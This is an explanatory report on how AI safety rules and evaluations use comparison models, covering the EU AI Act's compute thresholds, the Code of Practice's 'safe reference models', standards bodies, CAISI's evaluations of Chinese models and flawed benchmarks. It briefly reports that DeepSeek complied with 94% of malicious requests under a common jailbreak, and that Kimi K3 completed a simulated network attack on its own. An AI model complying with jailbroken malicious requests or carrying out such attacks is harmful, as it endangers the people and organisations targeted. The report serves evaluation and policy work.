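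On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared rule for leading developers. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. To cross the first, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. If all the leading developers accepted such a rule, they would no longer have a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to relax their own.

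OpenAI also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety measures and human abilities improve. AI would then be measured against people instead of a competitor's model. If people's measured abilities included what they can do with AI tools, each new generation of models could raise the limit for the next.

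## How EU rules made existing models a legal yardstick, 2024 to 2026

Companies chose to write comparisons with competitors' models into their policies, but in the European Union such comparisons are part of the law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses the most advanced models as the reference for deciding which new ones carry its heaviest duties. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to comply with the Act, uses comparisons with models already on the market to lighten some of those duties.

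### A definition that moves and a number that stays put

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 3(64) defines these capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act doesn't name the most advanced models, so legislators need not amend the definition whenever a better model appears.

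But a model could also drop out of the definition without becoming any safer. For example, a model that matches the best of 2024 and can help a novice with one stage of making a pathogen would still give the same help in 2027, when the leading models may be far ahead of it. The definition sets no date for deciding which models are the most advanced, so it is unclear whether this model would still count.

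In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the independent experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code ask the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would bind about 5 to 15 providers. This narrow reading lets a small regulator concentrate on the newest dangers, but a dangerous ability could get less attention as it becomes common, just when more people can misuse it.

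Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training operations by multiplying its parameter count by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

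### How the thresholds compare with the models of 2023

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but outside estimates commonly put it at around 2 × 10^25 operations. CSET (2025) lists GPT-4 among the models above the EU threshold, along with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times the EU's, which was above GPT-4 and aimed at the next generation of models.

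| | EU AI Act | US executive order of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Compared with GPT-4's estimated compute | About half | About five times |
| Effect on a model above it | Presumption that the systemic-risk duties apply | Developer reports to the federal government |
| Who can or could change it | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The Secretary of Commerce |
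| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 |

A fixed threshold based on the models of 2023 gradually diverges from a definition based on the best models at any given time. The chairs of the safety chapter say that the EU threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the best models.

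The compute threshold can also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 halved every year, a developer could match it after three years with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Unlike GPT-4, the new model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators as technology develops. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The chairs asked the Commission to make such challenges quick and reliable, to update the number, and to explore thresholds that take capabilities into account. A capability threshold would follow the definition more closely, but the Commission would have to choose benchmarks for it and replace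 them as they saturated.

### From originator models to reference models

The Code's use of existing models to lighten duties fits proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to safety tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. By their reasoning, a regulator should not demand an expensive evaluation if a cheaper one would be just as informative. Repeating a full set of tests on a model no more dangerous than its predecessor might fail that requirement.

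The idea developed over several drafts, the first of which appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told signatories to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. "Originator" suggests a model from which developers derive another. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on that draft, welcomed a measure that would avoid duplicated effort on derived models.

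The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, uses the term "safe reference models" and does not require the new model to be derived from the reference. A company can therefore compare its model with an unrelated one, including a competitor's, if it knows enough about the other model. This appears to widen the original idea considerably.

### What makes a model a safe reference

A company judges a reference separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter sets three conditions:

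1. The model came onto the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the assessment must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, the safety report that a signatory writes for each model.
2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
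3. Nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office must receive the report but doesn't have to approve it.

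Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can become references without a full assessment under the Code, an exemption similar to the one for American predicate devices from before 1976. The third condition excludes older models with known serious problems, but a model can still qualify if nobody has looked for its problems. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so a company could use such a model as a reference before the model meets the Act's requirements.

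Whether a model counts as "safe" depends heavily on its safeguards, as Claude Opus 4 illustrates. Anthropic released it in May 2025, early enough to meet the first condition. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, uses the same model to help define a high-risk tier. Because Anthropic took precautions against biological risk with Claude Opus 4, the draft presumes that any model with similar biology scores belongs in that tier. These uses are compatible because strong safeguards can keep the risk from a model with dangerous abilities acceptable. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would not be similarly safe.

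METR's draft describes reference models as models "with established safety records", but neither the draft nor the Code requires a minimum time in use. The Code is looser in this respect than the EU's railway rules, which require a record in use.

### When a new model is similarly safe or safer

Once a signatory has a reference, it can treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if the new model meets three further conditions:

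1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

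Under the second condition, a company that releases a model much more capable than any before it can't use the status for the risks that those capabilities affect. The natural candidates are smaller versions of an existing model, cheaper replacements and modest updates.

The status affects four duties:

| Duty | What a signatory must normally do | With the status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Have independent outside evaluators test the model for the risk | May rely on its own evaluators |
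| Monitoring after release | Give enough outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Need not provide this access |
| Report updates | Update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months | Need not make the regular updates |
| Public information | Publish a summary of the Model Report if this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Need not publish one |

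Under the Code, the exemption from six-monthly updates for similarly safe models applies only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the signatory has identified. The Code does not repeat that requirement for public summaries, so a company might claim that it need not publish one because its model is similarly safe for a single risk. That reading would be strained, since the summary covers all the risks together.

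Finding that a new model is similarly safe to a reference model reduces the checks on it but does not by itself permit its release. The signatory must still identify the model's risks, test it, decide whether the risks are acceptable, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. That report must justify both the choice of reference model and the finding that the new model is similarly safe.

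METR's draft goes slightly further than the Code by allowing the developer's own evaluations to be "lighter-touch" when a model is similarly safe. The Code's specific exemptions cover outside evaluation but do not mention the developer's own. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code.

It is less clear whether a company may cite competitors when deciding that a risk is acceptable. The Code lists the capabilities of other models on the market as useful information, but requires risk tiers to be based on the model's own capabilities. That requirement fits poorly with a clause letting a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has none, but it does not expressly prohibit such a clause.

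### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company released model R in April 2025 and plans to release a cheaper model, N, in December 2026. R meets the conditions for a safe reference model, and the company wants to treat N as similarly safe with respect to cyberattack risk. It runs both models on two benchmarks. The figures are invented.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Model R | Model N | Difference | 95% margin of error |
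|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 5,000 | 71.0% | 69.5% | −1.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 400 | 42.0% | 43.0% | +1.0 point | ±6.9 points |

N scored one point higher on the cyber benchmark. The company could argue that this doesn't matter because the difference is much smaller than the margin of error. But by that argument, N would also pass with a score of 48%, and an even smaller benchmark would make passing easier. Drug trials have a similar weakness when careless work makes two treatments look alike.

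The Code's wording supports a stricter approach. The Code allows only a *negligible* margin of error, and 6.9 points is hardly negligible when the scores are around 42%. Signatories must also allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A careful company might use the method of a non-inferiority trial and decide in advance that N may be at most two points better at cyberattacks. The result above is compatible with N being anywhere from 5.9 points worse to 7.9 points better, so N would not yet qualify.

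The company could then build a larger benchmark. If R scored 42.0% and N 42.2% on 8,000 tasks, the interval would run from 1.3 points worse to 1.7 points better, and N would pass. But a benchmark of 8,000 cyber tasks is no longer very light-weight. The company might need fewer tasks if both models tend to succeed on the same ones, because the margins above treat the two results as independent.

Even then, N must meet the other conditions. If N can work unsupervised for days and R could not, N might attack many organisations at once, which would be a materially different scenario. If the company served R behind filters but plans to publish N's weights, attackers could remove N's safeguards. Either difference could disqualify N, no matter how similar its scores are to R's.

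The company also has to judge each risk separately. If N qualified for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, the company could skip outside evaluation only for biological weapons.

The case also depends on what equal scores can show. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, gives a model segments of code in which the test's creators have planted flaws. A model that fails this easy version is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

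If R and N both fail such a test, the company has good evidence that neither is very dangerous in that respect. If both get nearly full marks, the test is saturated, and N could still be much better than R at real attacks. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude badly saturated ones, but it sets no minimum for how well a benchmark must distinguish between models.

### When a reference loses its status

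A reference can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another safe reference for any model that relied on the old one, or carry out everything it had skipped. If R lost its status on 1 March, the company would have until about 1 September to arrange outside evaluations of N or compare N with another model.

N could stay on the market during those six months, so they are mainly a deadline for replacing the evidence. But the company could not ignore the incident. The Code defines "similar models" to include safe reference models, and an incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update N's report within a reasonable time. If N's own risks were unacceptable, the company would have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

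This is stricter than the American rules for medical devices, which let later devices keep their clearances after the product they were compared with failed. It works less well if the reference model belongs to a competitor, because the company may not hear about problems the competitor reported only to the AI Office.

### Whether the rules favour established providers

A signatory needs sufficient visibility into its reference model, which the Code assumes it has for any model it developed itself. A company with several older models therefore has several possible references. A newcomer must either learn enough about another developer's model or put its own first model through the full process.

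The company that built an older model can usually still run it after withdrawing it from sale, but others can't unless they have the weights. This matters because the benchmarks must meet the Code's standards for model evaluation, and a score copied from an old system card might not.

The advantage has limits, because the Code also assumes that a signatory has visibility into any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. That could help a newcomer that works closely with another developer. Published weights alone might not be enough, since they don't reveal the training data or every safeguard. A newcomer with only the weights could argue that it has "sufficient" visibility, but it would have to leave a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know. In the hypothetical case, a company without full information about R might have to require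 N to score several points lower than R.

Using an eligible reference model probably saves a company a moderate amount of time and money. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and a 20-day public call is an example of a proper search for outside evaluators. A company that would otherwise do these one after the other would save about eight weeks per release, plus the evaluators' fees. Once a newcomer has fully assessed its first model, it can use that model as a reference for later ones.

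Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, objected more broadly to the third draft. It expected the compulsory assessments of biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control to shut out smaller and open developers, because scientists had not yet established how to measure those risks. It also doubted that only five to 15 companies would be affected, because small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems from open models. The final Code kept all three risks on its compulsory list, but lets smaller companies simplify their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

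The text therefore favours providers that already have an eligible model, especially one from before July 2025. But for a small developer, the cost of the first full assessment will probably matter more than the later savings.

### Whether references can form a chain

Suppose model B qualifies as similarly safe by comparison with model A. B can then serve as the reference for model C only if B has completed the "full" assessment, and the Code can be read either way on whether it has.

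On a strict reading, B has not completed the full process. The rule on lost references requires a signatory to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which implies that B's was incomplete. C would therefore have to be compared with A or with another fully assessed model.

The strict reading fits the Code's purpose better, and the Code tells signatories to interpret it with that purpose in mind. The lenient reading, on which B has done everything the process requires, also has some support. The exemption from outside evaluation is part of the Code's evaluation rules, so a company that uses it is still following those rules. The same rules excuse a signatory that searches properly for outside evaluators and finds none, and it would be odd to say that such a company can never complete an assessment.

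The choice affects how far standards could drift. With an allowance of two points on a cyber benchmark, five successive models could gain a total of ten points under the lenient reading without any outside evaluation. If A remained the reference, none of them could be more than two points better than A. Under either reading, the signatory would still have to find each model's risks acceptable.

Even under the strict reading, a company can fully assess a much more capable model, find its risks acceptable under its own criteria and use it as the reference for later models. The first reference model may also be an older one that never had a full assessment. The Code therefore makes it harder to build a long series of lightly checked models, but it doesn't set the level of risk at the start of the series or stop that level from rising.

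### Models weaker than an open one

The Code's security rules also use existing models as a reference point, but with a simpler test and fewer safeguards. Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. This is a marginal-risk argument whose baseline includes existing AI models. The open model doesn't have to be safe or to have been assessed. A powerful open release by any developer can therefore end the security duties for weaker closed models across the EU.

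The Code does not specify how to compare models that are strong in different areas. An open model might be better at mathematics and programming but worse at biology, perhaps because its developer removed hazardous material from the training data. A closed model with a lower average score could still be worth stealing for its knowledge of pathogens. This problem would not arise if "inferior" meant inferior in every dangerous capability, but the Code does not define it that way.

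### What outsiders can see

CSET says the limits on publication significantly reduce public scrutiny. It describes summaries as necessary only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. The EU wording is even more lenient, because a model needs to match only one safe reference model to be exempt. A company whose models are all similarly safe also need not publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

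The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Signatories must normally give it their frameworks and Model Reports without redactions, and it can ask for further samples of test results. CSET says the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls it a powerful incentive for safer development. The AI Office's ability to check the comparisons in these reports depends partly on its staff, and the chairs supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

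The provision matters only to companies that use the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET reports that Meta said it would not sign. A company that stays outside the Code must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

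Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. A company that relied on the reference-model provision would have to justify doing so to the AI Office in its Model Report, but might not have to publish even a summary of that report. Its public framework could describe the provision, as METR's example does, without revealing which models the company had applied it to.

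## Who chooses the comparison in standards bodies and government laboratories, 2025 to 2026

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company chooses its own reference model and must justify it. Formal AI standards also tend to leave the choice open. Government laboratories have to make the choice, because they need something to test a model against. Since September 2025, the US government has published a series of evaluations comparing Chinese models with American ones.

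### What formal standards leave open

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC have a similar committee, JTC 21. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains that an international standard is developed by consensus and needs the approval of a recognised body. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while IEC reviews its standards at intervals of three to 12 years.

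Those intervals make it impractical to name a reference model in a standard. By May 2026, US government evaluators had replaced all three main American models they had used for comparison in December 2025. If a new ISO standard had named those models that December, they could have stayed in the text until its first review in 2030.

The need for consensus probably also discourages standards bodies from naming a specific benchmark. Any given benchmark would make some members' products look better than others', while requiring members to justify their choice of benchmark would burden them all about equally.

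Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of five AI companies with general standards on risk. They found the standards more systematic but often abstract, and slow to change. Their recommendations for future standards include three that bear on comparisons:

- A company that measures marginal risk should state its baseline, as Alaga and Chen also recommend.
- It should give reasons for its risk criteria, and refer to established thresholds from other fields where they exist.
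- If it relies on results from comparable models, it should assess how the differences between the models might affect the risk.

The last of these resembles the EU railway rule that a reference system must operate under similar conditions. All three would make a comparison easier to check, but a company could still pick the reference model. The advice to refer to established thresholds also favors whichever thresholds came first.

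NIST is taking a similar approach to a proposed standard on testing AI. It writes early texts called "zero drafts" to speed up the work of standards committees, and it decided that the draft for this standard would not focus on specific methods. In its outline, NIST expects organisations to define their own objectives, turn these into requirements and select the most suitable approach.

A company in that position will probably select a test that its auditors and customers already recognise. Branford and Kraft argue that many benchmarks have become de facto standards because developers and buyers use them to decide which models to build on or deploy. A committee that declines to name a test may therefore unintentionally strengthen the existing default.

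### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers how to set objectives, select benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version.

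In a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, at least one other group, NAAIMES (2026), already recommends the draft for more detail on testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. The NAAIMES document excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it does not help readers decide which comparison would show that a model is safe enough.

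NIST is also working on alternatives to well-known public tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. A separate NIST programme, AITE, will test models on data their developers have not seen. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers would find it harder to prepare a model for either kind of test, but an organisation that builds its own evaluation has no earlier results from others to compare with.

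### CAISI's comparison models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate China's most advanced models. SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the first such evaluation described the Chinese models as "adversary AI". The table lists the main comparison models in five evaluations.

| Published | Model under test | Main comparison models | Capability benchmarks |
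|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 13, out of 19 benchmarks in all |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4, the three DeepSeek models | 8 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 |
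| July 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | The US models best at cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | 2, both on cyberattacks |

After CAISI tests a Chinese model, it often uses that model as a comparison when testing the next one. GLM-5.2 went from tested model to comparison model in about two weeks. Medical devices become predicates for later devices in much the same way, but CAISI's comparisons don't determine whether anyone may sell a model, and they always include leading American models.

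NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark in the first evaluation. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

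How far ahead American AI appears depends on the American model. In December, CAISI published scores on eight capability benchmarks for three of the four US models and for DeepSeek V3.1:

| US model | Benchmarks on which DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 of 8 |
| gpt-oss | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5 is the right comparison for deciding which country has the most capable model. But people who want to download a model and run it privately can't use GPT-5, so gpt-oss is a more relevant comparison for them. DeepSeek's model beat gpt-oss on everything except the two cyber benchmarks, although its poor resistance to malicious requests might matter more to these users.

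MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that the four American models CAISI tested did not include xAI's Grok, which had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language. CAISI's test of misleading answers concerned Chinese government narratives, so Grok's known faults would not necessarily have changed that result. But NIST's announcement doesn't explain why CAISI chose those four models, which cannot represent every American developer.

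### Two months behind or eight

The choice of benchmarks strongly affected how DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with other models. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), using its own set of tests, found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combined its results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with this probability:

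*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro received 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

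Most of V4 Pro's deficit comes from three of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Developer | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | CAISI | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | ARC Prize Foundation | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | OpenAI | 81% | 74% | 7 |
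| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | New York University researchers | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | OpenAI | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Average of three mathematics tests | CAISI, from student competitions | 98% | 96% | 2 |

CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, which rules out picking tests after seeing the results, but the set could still happen to suit American models. DeepSeek may also have prepared its model for well-known public tests, which would make less familiar tests a fairer measure. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so developers would have had little chance to train on them. But CTF-Archive is public and has the largest gap, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

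Two of the nine tests come from OpenAI, whose models CAISI uses for comparison. Branford and Kraft describe why such ties cause concern. OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise a new model, with only a verbal agreement that it would not train on the problems. CAISI's scores show no sign of a similar advantage for OpenAI. In July 2026, both of Anthropic's comparison models scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience.

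### A rule for choosing the cheapest rival

CAISI gave a clear rule for choosing the American model in its cost comparison with V4 Pro. It excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

This rule made the comparison harder for DeepSeek because it excluded the expensive American models that would have made V4 Pro look like a bargain. The rule is sensible for buyers, who would want to know about the closest alternative. But buyers care about the cost of a finished task, and a model with a high price per token can cost less per task if it uses few tokens. The rule would have excluded such a model before CAISI measured its cost per task.

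In September 2025, CAISI found that one US reference model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In the later comparison, the Chinese model mostly cost less, but both the Chinese and the American models had changed.

### Comparing a product with a bare model

CAISI configured the US models differently depending on what it was measuring. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the capability tests used versions of the US models without their system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The safeguard tests used the public versions, with the filters on.

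GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either case. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers to match what users would get by hosting it themselves. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Some of that difference may come from the filters. AILuminate's grades mix complete systems with bare models in a similar way.

CAISI's configuration is suitable for assessing what an attacker could do with downloaded weights. It is less suitable for judging Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which it warns might give different results.

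### When a lag hides an absolute danger

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its main conclusion as a comparison, placing K3 significantly below the leading models but above GLM-5.2, which the institutes regarded as the best open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June.

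One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. This finding is about K3's absolute ability, which the comparison with American models would not have revealed. A country's models could remain eight months behind the leaders indefinitely and still reach every fixed level of danger eight months after them.

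### Inspect as a shared harness

A test harness is the software that gives a model tasks and tools, then records its answers. UK AISI publishes one called Inspect, along with a collection of ready-made tests.

CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for its agentic tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It took the Inspect version of FrontierScience from UK AISI's collection. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, came from Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI rebuilt it in Inspect and tuned the agent to match the official version closely.

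A common harness removes one source of disagreement between laboratories, but CAISI's scores can still differ from those of developers who use other software. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10%, far more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on those tests.

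A reference model's score can change between assessments even when its weights are fixed. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of early July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The joint assessment does not explain the change. K3 scored 32%, well above both figures, so the ranking was unaffected, but a change of this size could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

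Inspect could encourage the use of established benchmarks, since a test already adapted for it takes less work to run. CAISI's decision to rebuild ExploitBench shows that the extra work is only a modest obstacle for a government laboratory. A small research group might be more likely to use a test that has already been adapted.

### What decided the choices

Six practical considerations recur in these evaluations and in AILuminate's reference rule.

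| Criterion | Whether it favours incumbents | Evidence that it decided a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, if developers give evaluators special access; open weights also help newcomers | Strong. The way K3 was hosted limited which cyber tests the institutes ran, and AILuminate considers only small open-weight models |
| Cost | Usually, because somebody has already paid to set up an established test | Strong in one case, where token prices helped to select GPT-5.4 mini; otherwise indirect |
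| A version that stays fixed | Yes for old tests; among models, it favours those with open weights | Weak |
| Existing results | Yes | Suggestive. CAISI still uses results from older benchmarks |
| Public familiarity | Yes | Suggestive. NIST used three "common" benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method |
| National interest | It favours leading domestic models | Strong for the choice of countries, but not for particular models |

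CAISI has sometimes improved a test rather than keeping it fixed. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it expanded its set of questions on Chinese censorship and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those of September 2025.

An evaluator can switch to a new test and still use existing results, because item response theory can link old and new tests. Suppose model P was run only on an old test, R only on a new one, and Q on both. Q's results show the relative difficulty of the two tests, so the evaluator can place P and R on the same scale even if P is no longer available. In July 2026, CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, six of which it called "historical".

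This makes it easier to adopt a new benchmark, but the method assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task. If R's developer had trained it specifically for the new test, the link would make R look better than P even if P were more capable in general.

Choosing a benchmark because it is familiar is easiest to defend when the benchmark itself is not what the report is about. NIST AI 800-3, a report on measuring uncertainty, uses results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Readers who already know those tests can concentrate on the statistics. But familiarity is poor evidence of a benchmark's quality. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition.

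## What it took to retire established benchmarks in 2026

Several well-known tests lost much of their standing in 2026, which gives some evidence of how firmly researchers are locked in to their benchmarks. These tests measure what models can do rather than how safe they are, but they matter to safety policies because a company that promises extra safeguards for models above some level of ability needs a way to tell which models have reached it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that benchmark results inform the company's decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

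A faulty test can make a safety policy too lax or too strict in practice. If the test rejects correct answers, a dangerous model may look too weak to need safeguards. If a model saw the answers during training, it may look stronger than it is, which could trigger safeguards too early. An inflated score could also make a comparison between models too lenient. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, it is easier for a newer model to count as no more capable than the reference model if the reference model's score is inflated.

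### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. In August 2024 OpenAI published a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

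OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains what went wrong. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

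- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. One looked for a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for work that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole test. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. The true share of flawed problems may be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 usually solved.

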